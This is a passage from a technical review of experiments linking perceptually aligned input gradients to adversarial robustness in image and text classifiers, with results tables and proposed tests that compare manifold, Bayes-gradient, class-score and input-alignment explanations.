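$$-\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_i\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla f_i(x),\,g(x,i)\big)\Big].$$

The reference is meant to show how the image $x$ should change to look more like class $i$. They tried four kinds:

- One image: $r_i-x$, where $r_i$ is one arbitrary training image of class $i$.
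- Class mean: $r_i-x$, where $r_i$ is the average image of class $i$.
- Nearest neighbour: $r_i-x$, where $r_i$ is the image of class $i$ closest to $x$ in a limited sample.
- Score-based: a diffusion model's score for class $i$ minus its score for all images, at a medium noise level.

The first experiment used points on a straight line in the plane, in six clusters that alternate between two classes. Because the points lie on a line, the nearest-neighbour reference is exactly tangent to the data. A small network classified every test point correctly with or without the penalty. Under Euclidean attacks of length 15, its accuracy was 75.5 per cent with the penalty and zero without it. Boundaries halfway between the clusters would have kept accuracy above 99 per cent, so the penalty did not produce the best classifier.

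The experiments on photographs used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. One of them needs no gradients, so a network can't score well just by making its gradients useless to the attacker. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and for a vision transformer trained from scratch.

| Training | ResNet, no attack | ResNet, Euclidean 0.5 | ResNet, 8/255 per pixel | Transformer, no attack | Transformer, Euclidean 0.5 |
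|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 |
| One image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 | 78.1 | 15.5 |
| Class mean | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 | 79.0 | 13.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 | 79.0 | 13.9 |
| Score-based | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 | 81.3 | 57.8 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 72.8 | 43.0 |
| Adversarial, per pixel | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 | 62.2 | 42.8 |

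All four references made the networks much more robust. With the score-based one, the ResNet came close to the robustness of adversarial training but lost 15 points of accuracy on clean images, compared with 7 under Euclidean adversarial training. Accuracy under Euclidean attack rose with the penalty weight, from 22.5 per cent at $\lambda=0.1$ to 48.3 at 0.5 and 55.4 at 2. The images produced by large attacks also looked more like the target class at higher weights, though Ganz and colleagues judged this by eye.

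The effect appears across several datasets and architectures. On CIFAR-100, the score-based network reached 29.3 per cent accuracy under Euclidean attack, against 30.5 for adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached 25.2 per cent, against 2.4 for standard training. Three older convolutional networks and a network without convolutions or attention reached 36 to 42 per cent on CIFAR-10. On STL, which has only 5,000 training photographs, the score-based network reached 66.0 per cent, against 46.3 for adversarial training. However, adversarial training does badly with so little data, and its accuracy was only 55 per cent even without an attack.

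### Whether the penalty makes the network smoother

Ganz and colleagues point out that their penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, whereas a gradient-norm penalty depends only on its length. But changing the direction can also change the length. If $\tau$ is the tangent fraction and $P$ the projection onto the tangent space, then

$$\|\nabla f\|=\frac{\|P\nabla f\|}{\tau}.$$

To classify the training images, the output must change by a roughly fixed amount along the manifold. If the tangent part of the gradient is fixed, doubling the tangent fraction halves the gradient's length. In the two-pixel example, going from $f$ to $g$ raises the fraction from 0.45 to 1 and shortens the gradient from 3.16 to 1.41. The off-manifold account predicts this smoothing, so here the shorter gradient is part of the explanation rather than a flaw in the experiment.

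The heuristic references may smooth the network for a less interesting reason. Suppose each logit gradient equals $c\,(r_i-x)$ with the same constant $c$ and a fixed image $r_i$ for each class. Then

$$f_i(x)=-\frac c2\|x-r_i\|^2+b_i,\qquad f_i(x)-f_j(x)=c\,(r_i-r_j)\cdot x+\text{constant}.$$

Whatever the images $r_i$ show, the differences between this classifier's logits are linear, so its decision boundaries are flat and it has no small-scale variations for an attacker to exploit. Such a simple classifier would do badly on CIFAR-10, so the trained networks can't have matched their references this closely, but the penalty pushes them in that direction.

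The results give some support to this explanation. On the ResNet, an arbitrary image of the class worked better than the nearest neighbour. If accurate local directions were what mattered, the nearest neighbour should have worked better, because it is a better guide to the local shape of the data. But it changes abruptly from one image to the next, while the arbitrary image stays the same.

The success of the score-based reference is harder to attribute to smoothness alone, especially on the transformer, where it was far ahead of the others. This reference is also the closest to the Bayes classifier's gradient, so its success supports the account based on that gradient. But the difference between the two scores is the gradient of the Bayes classifier for noisy images, which is a smoothed classifier. Ganz and colleagues reject the similar experiment in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*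 (2019) as a test of cause because it trains a student network to copy the gradients of an adversarially trained teacher. Their own score-based reference has a milder form of the same problem, since its implicit teacher is robust to noise.

They report neither the lengths of the gradients nor a training run with meaningless references. A useful control would give each class a fixed picture of blurred noise as $r_i$. If networks trained this way became about as robust as with real images, the content of the reference would hardly matter. Controlling for gradient length alone would not settle the question, because alignment is supposed to work partly by shortening gradients.

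### Image edges as the reference

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on full-size ImageNet photographs and rewarded a high cosine similarity between the input gradient of one logit and the image's edge map. They chose the logit at random at each step, favouring classes to which the network assigned higher probability. The edge map is the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical brightness changes at each pixel, so it is the same whichever class's logit is chosen.

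The attacks in the table change each pixel by up to 4/255. The last two columns give the correlation between gradient size and edge strength, both on a logarithmic scale.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Correlation, logit gradient | Correlation, loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2 | 0.0 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8 | 35.0 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
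| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.8 | 51.6 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 56.2 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Aligning gradients with image edges gave about 60 per cent of the robustness of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues regard this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The result is hard to reconcile with the more specific accounts, none of which predicts this direction. An edge map is neither a score nor a Bayes gradient, and brightening every edge in a photograph is not obviously a change along the data manifold.

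Part of the imposed alignment may come from a function added equally to all the logits, which has no effect on the predictions. This function cancels in the loss gradient, and in the edge-trained network the loss gradient is less aligned with the edges than the logit gradient is. In the other networks, the two gradients have almost equal correlations with the edges.

Two variants of the experiment failed. Aligning the loss gradient instead of the logit gradient left the cosine at zero after 27 epochs. Aligning the saliency map, which contains the gradient's absolute values, matched the map to the edges but did not make the network robust. The gradient's magnitude followed the edges, but its sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. This variant comes close to the missing control because its gradient is large in the right places but isn't smooth. It also means that a map of absolute values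 can look perceptually aligned on a network that is easy to fool.

The gradient-norm penalty contains no information about edges, yet it produced more robustness than edge alignment did, and nearly the same alignment as adversarial training. The penalty may have seemed less effective than it is in earlier comparisons because they used ReLU networks. In a ResNet-50, replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function raised the penalised network's accuracy under attack from 6.8 to 30.0 per cent.

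The change in gradient length is also probably too large for tangency alone to explain. The average length of the loss gradient was 28.7 in the standard transformer and 0.31 in the adversarially trained one. If the tangent part had stayed the same, the standard network's tangent fraction could have been at most about 0.01. Standard face classifiers have had fractions of 0.14 or more, so robust training probably shrinks the tangent part too. These averages are only a rough guide, since a few images with very long gradients can dominate them.

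### Changing the fit of the implicit density

Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether logit gradients look better when the density implied by the logits fits the data better. They trained with score matching and estimated its trace term from noisy copies of the image:

$$\operatorname{tr}\nabla_x^2 f_i(x)\approx\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_{v\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f_i(x+v)-f_i(x)\big].$$

When one adds noise to a photograph, the linear part of the change in the logit averages to zero, which leaves the curvature. Lowering the trace therefore makes the logit fall on average, as a log-density should. Without a limit, training drives the trace towards minus infinity by putting an infinitely sharp spike on every training image, so they added a small penalty on the square of the trace. They also trained a network to raise the trace, up to a fixed limit, to make the fit worse.

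The networks compared were all ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100. For each network, random inputs were moved along the gradient of a class logit, and an independently trained classifier labeled the resulting images.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Generated images labelled as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9 | 16.4 |
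| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.6 | 80.1 |

They also deleted the pixels that each network's gradient ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy remained. Score matching and the gradient-norm penalty gave the best rankings, and reversed score matching gave the worst. The result held when they tested all the altered images on the same standard network, which removes the advantage of a network that copes better with damaged images.

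The network trained with reversed score matching was more accurate than the score-matched one but had poor gradients, so accuracy doesn't guarantee good gradients. The density account has less support than it seems to, because the gradient-norm penalty, which favours a flat density, did at least as well as score matching, and both methods produce short gradients. Reversed score matching raises the trace, which also makes the logits more sensitive to noise, so the reversed network's poor gradients may come from roughness rather than a poor fit to the data.

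The ranking of the two successful methods depends on tuning. Across 20 settings of score matching, the share of generated images labelled as intended ranged from 1 to 86 per cent. The best setting beat the gradient-norm penalty, with a test accuracy of 75.4 per cent.

Srinivas and Fleuret did not test the networks against adversarial attacks. A better density model wouldn't necessarily make a network robust, because much of the improvement could be in a function shared by all the logits.

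### Tangent alignment on faces

Peng and colleagues imposed tangency itself. They took a face classifier, FaceNet, trained to recognise 100 people, and fine-tuned it for up to 30 more epochs with a reward for the tangent fraction of the summed logit gradients:

$$-\log p(y\mid x)-\beta\,\frac{\big\|P\sum_i\nabla f_i(x)\big\|}{\big\|\sum_i\nabla f_i(x)\big\|}.$$

The tangent spaces came from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, for which a random vector has a fraction of 0.144. The researchers then tried to reconstruct the faces of people in the training data from each network. A reconstruction counted as successful if a separate classifier recognised the right person.

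| Network | Tangent fraction | Squared length in the tangent space (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Successful reconstructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 3 | 96.53 | 77.92 |
| A | 0.253 | 6 | 94.92 | 79.68 |
| B | 0.339 | 11 | 93.75 | 80.76 |
| C | 0.406 | 16 | 91.80 | 69.72 |

As the fraction rose, the gradients looked more like faces. Reconstruction improved slightly and then became much worse, and Peng and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of accuracy. They ran only one attack per network, so the initial gain of three points could partly be chance. However, a second architecture showed the same rise and fall.

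The fall in accuracy is a problem for the off-manifold account, under which removing off-manifold sensitivity should not lower accuracy. The normal part may contain real differences between people, as in Haldar and colleagues' clusters. The autoencoder's tangent spaces may also be wrong, in which case the training removed sensitivity to useful directions. The result fits Bordt and colleagues' finding that alignment declines as a network fits its labels more closely. Fine-tuning for the same number of epochs with $\beta=0$ would show how much the extra training alone lowers accuracy.

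Using the summed gradient weakens the experiment. Peng and colleagues chose it to save computation, and justify it with the false claim that the average tangent fraction of the separate logit gradients is at least that of their sum. Suppose the first axis is tangent to the manifold and two logits have gradients $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. Each gradient has a tangent fraction of 0.32, but their sum is $(2,0)$, with a fraction of 1. Their difference, which determines the prediction, is $(0,6)$, with a fraction of 0. A network can therefore receive the full reward while its decisions depend only on changes off the manifold.

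The gradients used in the reconstruction attack also became more tangent in network B, so the training did more than exploit this loophole. However, that attack follows only a single logit.

Peng and colleagues did not measure adversarial robustness, but attacking network C would directly test the off-manifold account. If sensitivity along the manifold had stayed constant, the rise from 0.175 to 0.406 would have made the gradients 2.3 times shorter and the decision boundary about 2.3 times as far away. The test should use differences between logits, for the reason shown in the example.

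### A text classifier

Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, tried the penalty of Ganz and colleagues on text. They froze DistilBERT, a language model, and trained a classifier on its vector representations of product reviews. The 12 classes combined four languages with three star ratings. One reference pointed from the review's vector to that of a random review from the given class. Another, called Identity, was the review's own vector for every class.

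Across five attack settings, the classifier trained without a penalty was 8.9 to 36.5 per cent accurate. With the reference that pointed towards the class, accuracy was higher than this in every setting, at 25.7 to 49.3 per cent. With Identity, it was lower than without a penalty in every setting, at 8.0 to 28.3 per cent. The attacks make small continuous changes, so they presumably altered the vectors and not the words. The comparison covers only accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers were equally good on unaltered reviews.

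Identity pushes every logit gradient towards the input, so it tests input alignment almost directly, and it made the classifier less robust. This is evidence against the idea that a gradient's resemblance to the input itself protects the classifier. It doesn't contradict Etmann and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the gradient of the difference between two logits, not the gradient of each logit separately.

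### The direction of cause

Ganz and colleagues also added their penalty to adversarial training. Accuracy under Euclidean attack rose from 60.8 to 61.7 per cent with the standard method, and from 57.4 to 62.7 per cent with TRADES, a variant that explicitly balances accuracy and robustness. These gains suggest that alignment contributes to robustness and is not only a by-product of it, though adding another kind of regulariser might have produced similar gains.

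*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* cites Ganz and colleagues and Srinivas and colleagues as connecting robustness and alignment in both directions. The experiments show that penalizing the direction of a network's gradients can make it robust without training on attacked or noisy images, but not that the direction has to be perceptually meaningful. Arbitrary class images and plain edge maps also worked, while edge alignment that left the gradient's signs rough did not.

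A common cause would explain these results better than either property causing the other. A classifier that has to stay accurate while its output varies smoothly may end up both robust and aligned, whichever of the two the training rewards. Ganz and colleagues argue against this, saying that earlier work on gradient-norm penalties did not show perceptually aligned gradients. However, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that such a penalty made gradients smoother and easier to interpret, and Srinivas and Fleuret describe the gradients of their norm-penalised networks as highly perceptually aligned.

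## Predictions the accounts share and tests that separate them

Every account predicts that gradients look better in robust networks than in ordinary ones, so this observation cannot distinguish the accounts. The table lists five others. Each account appears there in a strict form, as a claim about where the gradient of a sufficiently robust network points: along the data manifold, along the Bayes classifier's gradient, along the class score, or along the image itself. Under boundary tilting, the gradient turns away from directions in which the data hardly vary. "Open" means that the account is compatible with either result.

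| Observation | Data manifold | Bayes gradient | Class score | Input alignment | Boundary tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust gradients look better | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| Tangent fraction rises | Predicted | Open | Open | Open | Predicted |
| Similarity to the score rises | Open | Open | Predicted | Open | Open |
| Gradient vanishes on a varying distractor | Open | Predicted | Excluded | Excluded | Open |
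| Alignment peaks, then falls | Open | Open | Open | Excluded | Open |
| Imposed alignment raises robustness | Predicted | Open | Open | Predicted | Predicted |

Three cells in the row for the tangent fraction are open. The Bayes gradient points off the manifold when the classes lie side by side, and the class score does so when the image is slightly off the manifold. Whether an image vector is tangent depends on the manifold's shape. Similarity to the score is also open for the manifold account, because two tangent vectors can be at right angles.

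The two exclusions in the distractor row hold only for the strict forms, in which the gradient equals the class score or the image. Such a gradient would mark the distractor, because the class score includes the slope of the distractor's own density and the image includes the distractor's pixels. A gradient could still become somewhat more similar to the image while its entries on the distractor shrink.

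In the row on peaks, each entry refers to the quantity that account describes. Srinivas and colleagues advise against training a network to be more robust than the Bayes classifier, which suggests that the gradient moves away from the Bayes gradient beyond that point. But with two equal Gaussian classes, the gradient's direction never changes, however strong the training, so their cell is left open. In a bias-free ReLU network, input alignment cannot fall while the linearised distance to the boundary grows, because the two are equal when computed from the logit difference. They need not be equal in a network with biases, so that cell would be open again.

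Forcing the gradient to be tangent to the data manifold should raise robustness only if the tangent part of the gradient doesn't grow. Even the Bayes classifier may be fragile if the classes are close together. A better fit to the density may come entirely from the function $h$ that all the logits share.

The Bayes and score columns differ only for single logits, because the score account adds a claim about $h$. Logit differences remove $h$, so a test that uses them can't separate the two accounts.

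### Where all the accounts coincide

Suppose the images lie in a flat 10-dimensional subspace through the origin of a 1,024-dimensional pixel space. Two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds in it, with centres $m$ and $-m$, standard deviation 1 in each of the ten directions, and $\|m\|=3$. For a linear subspace, as *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) describes, the score splits into a part within the subspace and a part that points back to it. The second part cancels in the difference between the two class scores:

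$$(m-x)-(-m-x)=2m.$$

This is also the log-odds gradient of the Bayes classifier. The boundary halfway between the clouds is perpendicular to $m$, so $m$ is the large-margin direction too. Because $m$ lies in the subspace, its tangent fraction is 1 and the boundary has no tilt. A typical positive-class image has length $\sqrt{9+10}\approx4.4$ and also resembles $m$, with a cosine of about 0.69 compared with a chance level of 0.03.

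A network that learned $m$ would do well on every measure, and one with a large random component in its gradient would do badly on all of them. If robust training only removes that component, all the measures rise together. The most common findings on real images may reflect nothing more specific than this removal.

Tests on flat data can still show whether tangency is enough to make a network robust. *Persistent Classification* (2024) projected MNIST onto a 28-dimensional linear subspace and trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,568 units. One network was trained with a penalty proportional to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the tangent fraction, and another with adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 per pixel. Both networks' gradients were more tangent than the baseline network's, and the penalised network's were slightly more tangent than the adversarially trained one's. But the penalty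 improved robustness only slightly, while adversarial training improved it much more.

So robust training does more than make gradients tangent, at least here. But the comparison doesn't control for gradient length. A gradient with a tangent part of 1 and a normal part of 3 has a tangent fraction of 0.32. Tripling the tangent part raises the fraction to 0.71, but it also lengthens the gradient from 3.2 to 4.2, which makes the network more sensitive. Reporting the lengths of both parts would show whether this happened in the penalised network.

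### Images on a circle

On a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin, the tangent at a point $x$ is perpendicular to $x$. The gradient's tangent part and its part along the image are therefore perpendicular too, and with $\alpha$ for the input alignment, Pythagoras gives

$$\tau^2+\Big(\frac{\alpha}{r}\Big)^2\le1,$$

with equality in the plane. The manifold account and the input account can't both be right in their strict forms.

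Robustness, measured as distance to the boundary, does not distinguish the accounts. For example, suppose $r=1$ and the points are labeled by whether they lie in the upper half of the circle. The classifiers $a(x)=x_2$ and $b(x)=x_2/\|x\|$ return the same value at every data point and have the same boundary, the horizontal axis. They are therefore equally accurate, and each data point is the same distance from the boundary under both. Yet the tangent fraction and alignment of $a$ are 0.87 and 0.5 at a point 30 degrees above the axis, and 0.17 and 0.98 at 80 degrees, while those of $b$ are 1 and 0 at both points.

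Robust training slightly favours $b$ over $a$. At 30 degrees, an attack of radius 0.3 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.20 for $a$ and to 0.22 for $b$. A gradient-norm penalty also favours $b$, whose gradient there has length 0.87, compared with 1 for $a$.

A ReLU network without biases cannot represent $b$. Its logits satisfy the identity that Etmann and colleagues use, $f(x)=x\cdot\nabla f(x)$, and the right-hand side is zero when the gradient is tangent to the circle. The network therefore can't have both a nonzero logit and a fully tangent gradient at the same point, however it is trained.

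A proposed experiment would train networks with and without biases on the circle at many robustness strengths and measure $\tau$ and $\alpha/r$ for the gradient of the logit difference. In the networks with biases, $\tau$ should approach 1 if the manifold account is right, and $\alpha/r$ should approach 1 if the input account is right. The networks should have equal accuracy, and the experimenter should report gradient length and how quickly the gradient turns between neighbouring points, since a smoother function could change $\tau$ or $\alpha/r$. A random vector scores 0.64 on average on both measures in the plane, and about 0.1 if the circle is placed in a 100-dimensional space.

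The test could extend to photographs. Rescaling every image to the same Euclidean norm puts them all on a sphere, and the inequality holds for any manifold within that sphere. The decoder that supplies the tangent spaces would need a final layer that applies the same rescaling.

Walker and colleagues give a reason why the number of training images also matters. In a bias-free network, any part of the gradient at right angles to an image has no effect on the output at that image. Training on clean images therefore gives no signal to remove that part, but penalizing the response to noise does. The argument for off-manifold robustness is nearly the same, but it differs on what the network has to keep. The part of the gradient along each image is enough when images are isolated, but when they are densely sampled, the output has to change between neighbours of different classes, which also requires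 a tangent part.

Walker and colleagues found that gradients align more closely with images as network size increases on a fixed amount of CIFAR-10 data, and less closely with data augmentation on digits. On the circle, one could increase the number of training points from ten to ten thousand and check whether gradients near the boundary change from radial to tangential.

### Points beside a thin manifold

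Just off a thin manifold, the class score points back toward it, while the Bayes gradient usually runs along it. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) proves the claim about the score in general. For data on a manifold and a fixed point close to it, the cosine between the score and the direction to the nearest manifold point tends to 1 as the noise level falls to zero.

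*Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) shows that at distance $v$ from the manifold and noise level $\sigma$, the score's pull towards the manifold has size $v/\sigma^2$, while the rest of the score stays bounded. At $v=0.1$, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the pull from 10 to 1,000. If the slope along the manifold is 1, the score's tangent fraction drops from about 0.1 to 0.001.

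Learned scores behave this way on simple shapes. Stanczuk and colleagues trained diffusion models on spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space. Around each test point, they collected the scores of 400 noisy copies and counted the directions in which these scores hardly varied. The counts were 11 and 51, close to the true dimensions, so the scores pointed almost entirely perpendicular to the spheres. The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on the manifold. If the data have some thickness, the score's pull toward the manifold stops growing once the noise level falls well below that thickness.

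Curvature makes the score point partly off the manifold, even for images exactly on it. Blurring a curved surface shifts the highest density slightly towards the inside of the curve, by an amount that *Curvature-driven manifold fitting under unbounded isotropic noise* (2026) calculates. For a unit circle the shift is $\sigma^2/2$, so the score on the circle has an inward component of about 0.5 at any small noise level. If a class is spread evenly around the circle, its score has no tangent component. Bordt and colleagues found the class score to be tangent on the manifold under assumptions that leave out this effect.

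One could test the score account without a diffusion model by moving images off a known manifold by increasing distances and measuring the normal part of the logit gradient. Under the score account, this part should point back to the manifold and grow in proportion to the distance. The gradient of the logit difference should show no such growth if the density of every class falls off in the same way. The classifiers need equal accuracy on the displaced images, and a displacement in a random tangent direction would serve as the baseline. The experimenter should compare networks whose gradients have similar lengths on the manifold, but should not rescale each gradient, because that would remove the growth being measured.

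With a diffusion model, it would be useful to compare the classifier's gradient at each displaced point with three directions: the full class score, its tangent part, and the difference between two class scores. *Improving the Euclidean Diffusion Generation of Manifold Data* (2025) trains a model to learn only the tangent part at low noise, which suits datasets with a known manifold. The comparison by Srinivas and colleagues doesn't establish which account is correct, because it used clean images, a perceptual distance and one noise level per dataset.

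An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret comes closest to a published test between the accounts. In it, a gradient-norm penalty improved gradients at least as much as score matching did. They do not explain why the penalty worked, but suggest that ordinary training may contain a hidden penalty of the same kind. The displacement test could separate density from smoothness in those networks. The score-matched network should show the pull back to the manifold. If the penalised network also shows it, smoothness somehow produces a density model.

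### Classes that lie side by side

Suppose the images of one class lie on the line $x_2=0.1$ and those of the other on $x_2=-0.1$, both running from $x_1=-1$ to $1$. The slanted boundary $x_2=0.05x_1$ classifies every image correctly, but the nearest images are 0.05 from it. Rotating the boundary to $x_2=0$ doubles that distance to 0.1 and reduces the tangent fraction from 0.05 to 0. The more robust classifier therefore has the smaller tangent fraction, which the Bayes account predicts and the manifold and tilting accounts do not.

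*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) argues that much vulnerability arises when a network can't separate the classes along the manifold and has to use the off-manifold direction, in which training converges more slowly. Further training therefore makes the boundary more robust, and the paper recommends second-order optimisers, which use curvature to converge faster. *How to track your tangent space* reports that the normal part of the Jacobian in trained networks is highly informative, which does not fit the idea that it is only noise.

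The simulation by Haldar and colleagues would be convenient for testing this. It uses known flat subspaces, a ReLU network with 2,000 hidden units, and 20-step attacks that move in the whole space, only along the manifold, or only across it. One could extend it by varying how much the classes overlap along the manifold, training with an ordinary and a second-order optimiser, and recording the tangent fraction and the distance to the boundary. The accounts predict different signs for the correlation between these two quantities. If the boundary is flat, dividing the distance under the unrestricted attack by the distance along the manifold also gives the tangent fraction, which would check the gradient measurement.

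Equal accuracy is too weak a control in this experiment, because the slanted and straight boundaries both classify the data perfectly. The networks should therefore reach the same training loss. The random baseline is again $\sqrt{k/d}$. Training with a gradient-norm penalty at several strengths would show whether smoothness changes the correlation.

### A distractor that varies

A random letter, unlike the fixed distractors of Shah and colleagues and Srinivas and colleagues, could separate the data manifold from the signal manifold. The following design is a proposal. Train one decoder on digits and another on letters, each with a 10-number code, and place a random digit above an independent random letter. Only the digit determines the label. The tangent space then has 10 directions that change the digit and 10 that change the letter. With $P_s$ for the projection onto the digit's directions,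 the deciding measurement is

$$\frac{\|P_s\,g\|^2}{\|P\,g\|^2}.$$

A random tangent vector gives 0.5 on average. The signal-manifold account predicts a value near 1 for robust networks, while the data-manifold account is consistent with any value. Under the score account, a single logit's gradient should also contain the slope of the letter's density.

The digit should always be on top, so that leakage from other images doesn't affect the result. Euclidean attacks are preferable because limits on each pixel favour sparse gradients for unrelated reasons. A network trained with a gradient-norm penalty, with gradients of similar length, would control for smoothness. All the networks should be equally accurate.

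Even a ratio of 1 would not show that the gradient matches the Bayes gradient. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a linear model must give zero weight to a pixel uncorrelated with the label, because any other weight would increase the squared error. The argument fails if the pixel helps interpret another one. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the lighting $n$ is standard normal noise, an object pixel records $y+n$, and a background pixel records $n$. The background pixel is independent of the label, but subtracting it from the object pixel recovers the label exactly.

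With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the least-squares weights on the object and background pixels are proportional to $(1+\lambda,\,-1)$:

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Background weight relative to object weight | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 97.7 |
| 9 | −0.1 | 86.7 |

Stronger regularisation removes the background from the gradient and makes the classifier worse. A clean-looking gradient can therefore be further from the Bayes gradient than a messy one. A second version of the dataset could test this by adding the same random shading to the digit and the letter. Under the Bayes account, robust gradients should keep some weight on the letter block only in that version. If the weight disappears in both versions, robust training suppresses weak features whether or not they are useful.

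### Moving the pixel origin

Moving the pixel origin changes the input alignment, as it did for the two-pixel classifiers. Adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate keeps accuracy, robustness, tangent fraction and the cosine with the score the same, so this comparison needs no training or further controls. Input alignment therefore cannot explain why a given gradient looks good, unless there is a reason to prefer one origin.

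Etmann and colleagues show how the choice of origin could matter. For a linear classifier with a constant term, the distance from $x$ to the boundary equals the input alignment at a shifted point $\xi$. For the two-pixel classifier $f(x)=3x_1-x_2-1$ at $(0.6,0.6)$, the shifted point is $(0.3,0.7)$, where the alignment is 0.063, the same as the distance. The shift is the same for every image in a linear classifier, which is why measuring from mid-grey made alignment and distance equal. In a deep network the shift varies between images, so no single origin makes the two equal for every image.

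Retraining would test whether the origin has any causal role. One could train bias-free networks on the same images with either black or mid-grey at zero, convert the gradients to pictures in the same way, and ask people to compare them. If people find the two sets equally clear although their input alignments differ, the input account becomes much less plausible. The comparison would need to control for accuracy, because a bias-free network has to classify an image and a scaled copy of it alike. This makes it ignore brightness when black is at zero and contrast when mid-grey is at zero, and one of these may be a better assumption for photographs.
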